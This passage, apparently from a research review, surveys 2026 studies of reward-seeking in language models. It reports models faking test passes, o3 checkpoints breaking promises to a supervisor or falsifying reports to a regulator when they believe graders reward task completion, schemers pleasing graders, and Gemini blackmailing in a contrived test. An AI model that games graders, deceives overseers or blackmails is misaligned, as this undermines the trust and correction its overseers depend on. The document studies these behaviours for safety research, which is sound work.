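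In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread. It is meant to help developers address the cause instead of suppressing the symptom. The researchers tested the framework on several RL pipelines, and they hope its measurements will also help to compare and test the arguments about why traits spread, most of which are still qualitative.

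This kind of decomposition can identify a cause, which the Price equation alone can't. But researchers have to score the trait before they can decompose it. If they score reward-seeking by what a model writes about its grader, they learn why that kind of writing became more common. They have to establish separately whether the writing reflects a motive.

### Seeking reward and hacking the grader

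People often treat reward hacking as proof that a model wants reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates the two. A model hacks its reward when it takes actions that its designers didn't intend but that score well. It seeks reward when it reasons about what would score well and acts on the answer. Either can occur without the other:

| | Doesn't reason about reward | Reasons about reward |
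|---|---|---|
| Unintended actions | A game-playing AI keeps its boat spinning in circles, which happens to score well | A model writes code that only fakes passing the tests, after concluding that this will score higher |
| Intended actions | A model solves a coding task without thinking about its score | A model decides against faking the tests because graders would probably notice |

A model's behavior shows which row of this table it belongs in, but not which column. Both models in the bottom row hand in honest code, and they differ only in what they would do if they predicted that nobody would notice a fake.

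Reading a model's reasoning helps identify its motives but isn't enough to establish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that, in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't match its subsequent actions.

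### Teaching a model what its grader wants

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes its behavior. Measuring it therefore requires changing those beliefs.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly, because capable models recognize that they are being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 concluded that the contrast between grader and user was a trap, and submitted the code that the user preferred. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. So the researchers trained the models on invented articles, papers and textbook passages that presented certain claims about graders as true. This method, called synthetic document finetuning, gives a model a belief without putting a suspicious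 sentence in the prompt.

A single belief isn't enough. Suppose that a model learns that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and then uses more of them. It may want to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like them, or simply have them on its mind after reading so much about them. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions and a rival authority prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The measure is

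grader gap = rate(grader for, rival against) − rate(grader against, rival for),

where each rate is how often that copy uses list comprehensions. If the documents just make list comprehensions more familiar, both rates rise and the difference stays near zero. A model that follows the rival has a negative gap.

The experiment used checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. The documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. Across 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow during RL, though more strongly in some evaluations than in others. The gap changed comparatively little when neither side was the grader, for example when the documents set users against the regulation, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more willing to obey any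 authority they had read about.

Style preferences are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents had it the other way round. The rates of breaking the promise were:

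| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise almost as often as the copy that broke it 87% of the time. The large gap between the two copies comes mostly from the other copy, which became honest once it believed that graders reward honesty. A developer who saw only that copy would think its honesty problem was solved. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets made honesty more prominent. The gap also grew from the early checkpoint to the late one on a second honesty test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

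The method's results made sense on models whose leanings the researchers already knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter users, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy's gaps favored the authority it had been trained to flatter. They also tested models that Redwood Research had independently trained to hack their rewards. Hacking training raised gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. Another model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less, consistent with Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the hacking less deeply.

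Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to showing a motive, because the late checkpoint's choice depended on what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed its developers wanted the opposite. But the experiment doesn't show why the grader matters to the model. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or pursues approval to protect some other goal. A schemer would therefore show a gap too, as long as it expected graders to have power over its future. Models with the other motives in the family that Redwood Research describes might also show one, since a model that wants to survive selection has reason to satisfy its grader.

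The evidence about what caused the motive is weaker. The gap grew while o3's RL continued, but nobody trained a second o3 from the same start with different rewards. Thinking about the grader may have spread because it earned reward, or because it accompanied careful reasoning that did. The hacking models do involve an intervention on training, which suggests that rewarding hacks increases sensitivity to graders. But we would still need to know whether attention to the grader helped those hacks succeed or merely accompanied them.

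### No effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer. The effect did not replicate.

This counts against the idea that any substantial amount of RL makes a model reward-seeking. It doesn't refute the result for o3, because the two models differ in several ways that could matter.

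The most obvious difference is how much the model gains from thinking about its grader. If Olmo's test cases are accurate, the best way to pass them is to write a correct program, and thinking about the grader adds little. It helps more when the grader has flaws or rewards things that the task description doesn't mention. OpenAI may have used more graders of this kind for o3, or a greater variety of tasks, which according to *Physics of RL* favors general strategies over local skill.

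The models also differed before RL began, and such differences can determine which traits spread during RL, as Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* gives direct evidence that earlier training stages change a related trait in Olmo. It measured how often the model's output states that someone may be testing it. The rate was about 1% in pretraining and rose substantially in supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers. It fell sharply in preference training, when the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then rose again in RL. If preference training also suppressed reasoning about graders, RL had little of that reasoning to reinforce.

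The same measurements show that Olmo's RL was strong enough to have such an effect. A later version, with about three more weeks of RL on the same data, talked about being tested roughly twice as often. But a model can notice a test without wanting to please the grader. For example, it can remark on the test and then do what the user asked.

The Olmo result may also be a failure of measurement. If the documents didn't change what Olmo believes about graders, the gap would be near zero before and after RL, whatever its motives. Højmark and colleagues could check their method against models with known leanings. An equivalent check for Olmo would be to train a copy to hack its rewards and confirm that its grader gap rises. The o3 trend also varied between evaluations, so a smaller set of evaluations could miss a real but modest effect.

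Since Olmo's checkpoints and training data are open, researchers could test the explanations one at a time. They could continue one copy's RL with graders that have consistent, undisclosed preferences, and give a second copy the same amount of RL with accurate tests. If only the first copy develops a grader gap, the motive's usefulness explains why it is there, in Wright's sense. If neither copy develops one, they could start again from a checkpoint before preference training.

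### Removing the examples doesn't remove the trait

RL starts from a model that earlier training has already shaped, so some traits that seem to come from RL may have come from that earlier training. In an analysis of Gemini, Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than from later stages such as RL. The researchers didn't expect this result, and they don't claim it holds for other companies' models.

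When fine-tuning causes a trait, leaving out the examples that show it often fails to remove the trait. Rosser and Lee tried this on a range of Olmo's habits, such as bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid, and the filtering had little effect on most of them.

In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Engels and Nanda studied traits including date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training set, varying only the source of the answers. The resulting model had both traits when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither when they were Olmo's original answers, which other companies' models had written. Two other teacher models gave the same pattern.

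Then they varied the answers to a small part of the prompts. For date confusion, they chose the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose the 540 where an answer involved role-play:

| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| From Gemini | From Olmo's training set | Present |
| From Olmo's training set | From Gemini | Absent |
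| None (prompts dropped) | From Gemini | Almost unchanged |

Gemini's answers to these few prompts are enough to produce the trait, and replacing them is enough to remove it, but deleting them has almost no effect. After deletion, the model has no examples for those prompts, so it relies on what it learned from thousands of other Gemini answers. Replacement gives it examples of doing something else. The circle of months also remained after its most direct evidence was deleted, because thousands of other words carried the same information.

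It isn't clear how the remaining answers pass on the trait. They may express it too mildly for a filter to catch, or the model may infer what kind of assistant would write such answers and take on the rest of that character. Engels and Nanda have evidence against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data, because it requires the teacher and student to start with the same weights, and theirs didn't. Their third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, hardly depended on the teacher, so a single "Gemini character" can't explain all three.

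These experiments identify a cause of a behavior unusually clearly, because the prompts and the student model stay fixed while the answers change. They don't show a motive. Engels and Nanda think that Gemini blackmails in this test because it readily plays roles, and that the role-play answers pass on this readiness rather than a wish to blackmail. RL may still contribute indirectly, because a teacher that acquired a trait through RL can pass it through its answers to students that had no RL.

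### Training beneficial traits

If unwanted traits can spread beyond the tasks where they arose, wanted ones may spread too. In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They defined fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that put these traits under pressure in twelve domains. In one, a user is about to publish a health article and asks whether a study the assistant cited earlier is real. Each conversation comes with criteria for grading the assistant's answer.

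They replaced 5% of an ordinary RL data mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on the ordinary mixture alone. The score on held-out conversations of the same kind rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The new model also did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, which included tests of deception and reward hacking. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

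Overlap between training and test topics doesn't seem to explain this. When the 5% was only health conversations, the model improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of cheating in code. When it contained no health or science, the model still improved on ten evaluations of physical and mental health. Models with the full set of traits were also harder to push toward harmful behavior with hostile prompts, and they kept more of their good behavior after further training on unsafe medical answers.

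Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main experiment with open models and their own data. It worked on GPT-OSS-20B, on held-out domains and on general alignment tests, but the effects on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data weren't good enough to teach newer models much, and that those models had less room to improve.

Jagadeesh and colleagues have shown that a small change in training data causes a broad change in behavior. It is less certain which part of the change was responsible, because the two models differ in both the conversations and what the graders reward. Training a third model on the same conversations, but rewarding ordinary helpfulness, would help separate the two effects.

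It is even harder to tell which motive the model learned. Training could have given it a general concern for honesty, or taught it that graders value honesty. The second would raise its scores on alignment tests in much the same way, since every test has a grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehavior may only update a model's beliefs about what earns reward. The resistance to harmful training fits a change in values somewhat better, but Jagadeesh and colleagues say they haven't isolated the source of that resistance.

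The contrastive method could help decide between these readings. Researchers could take the model with beneficial-trait training and its baseline, then train some copies of each on documents saying that graders reward finishing the task at any cost, and other copies on documents saying that graders reward honesty. They could then give all the copies the promise test. If the beneficial-trait training only changed beliefs about graders, the new documents should overwrite those beliefs, and the grader gap should be as large as the baseline's. If the model keeps its promises whatever it believes about the grader, its honesty no longer depends on expecting a reward.
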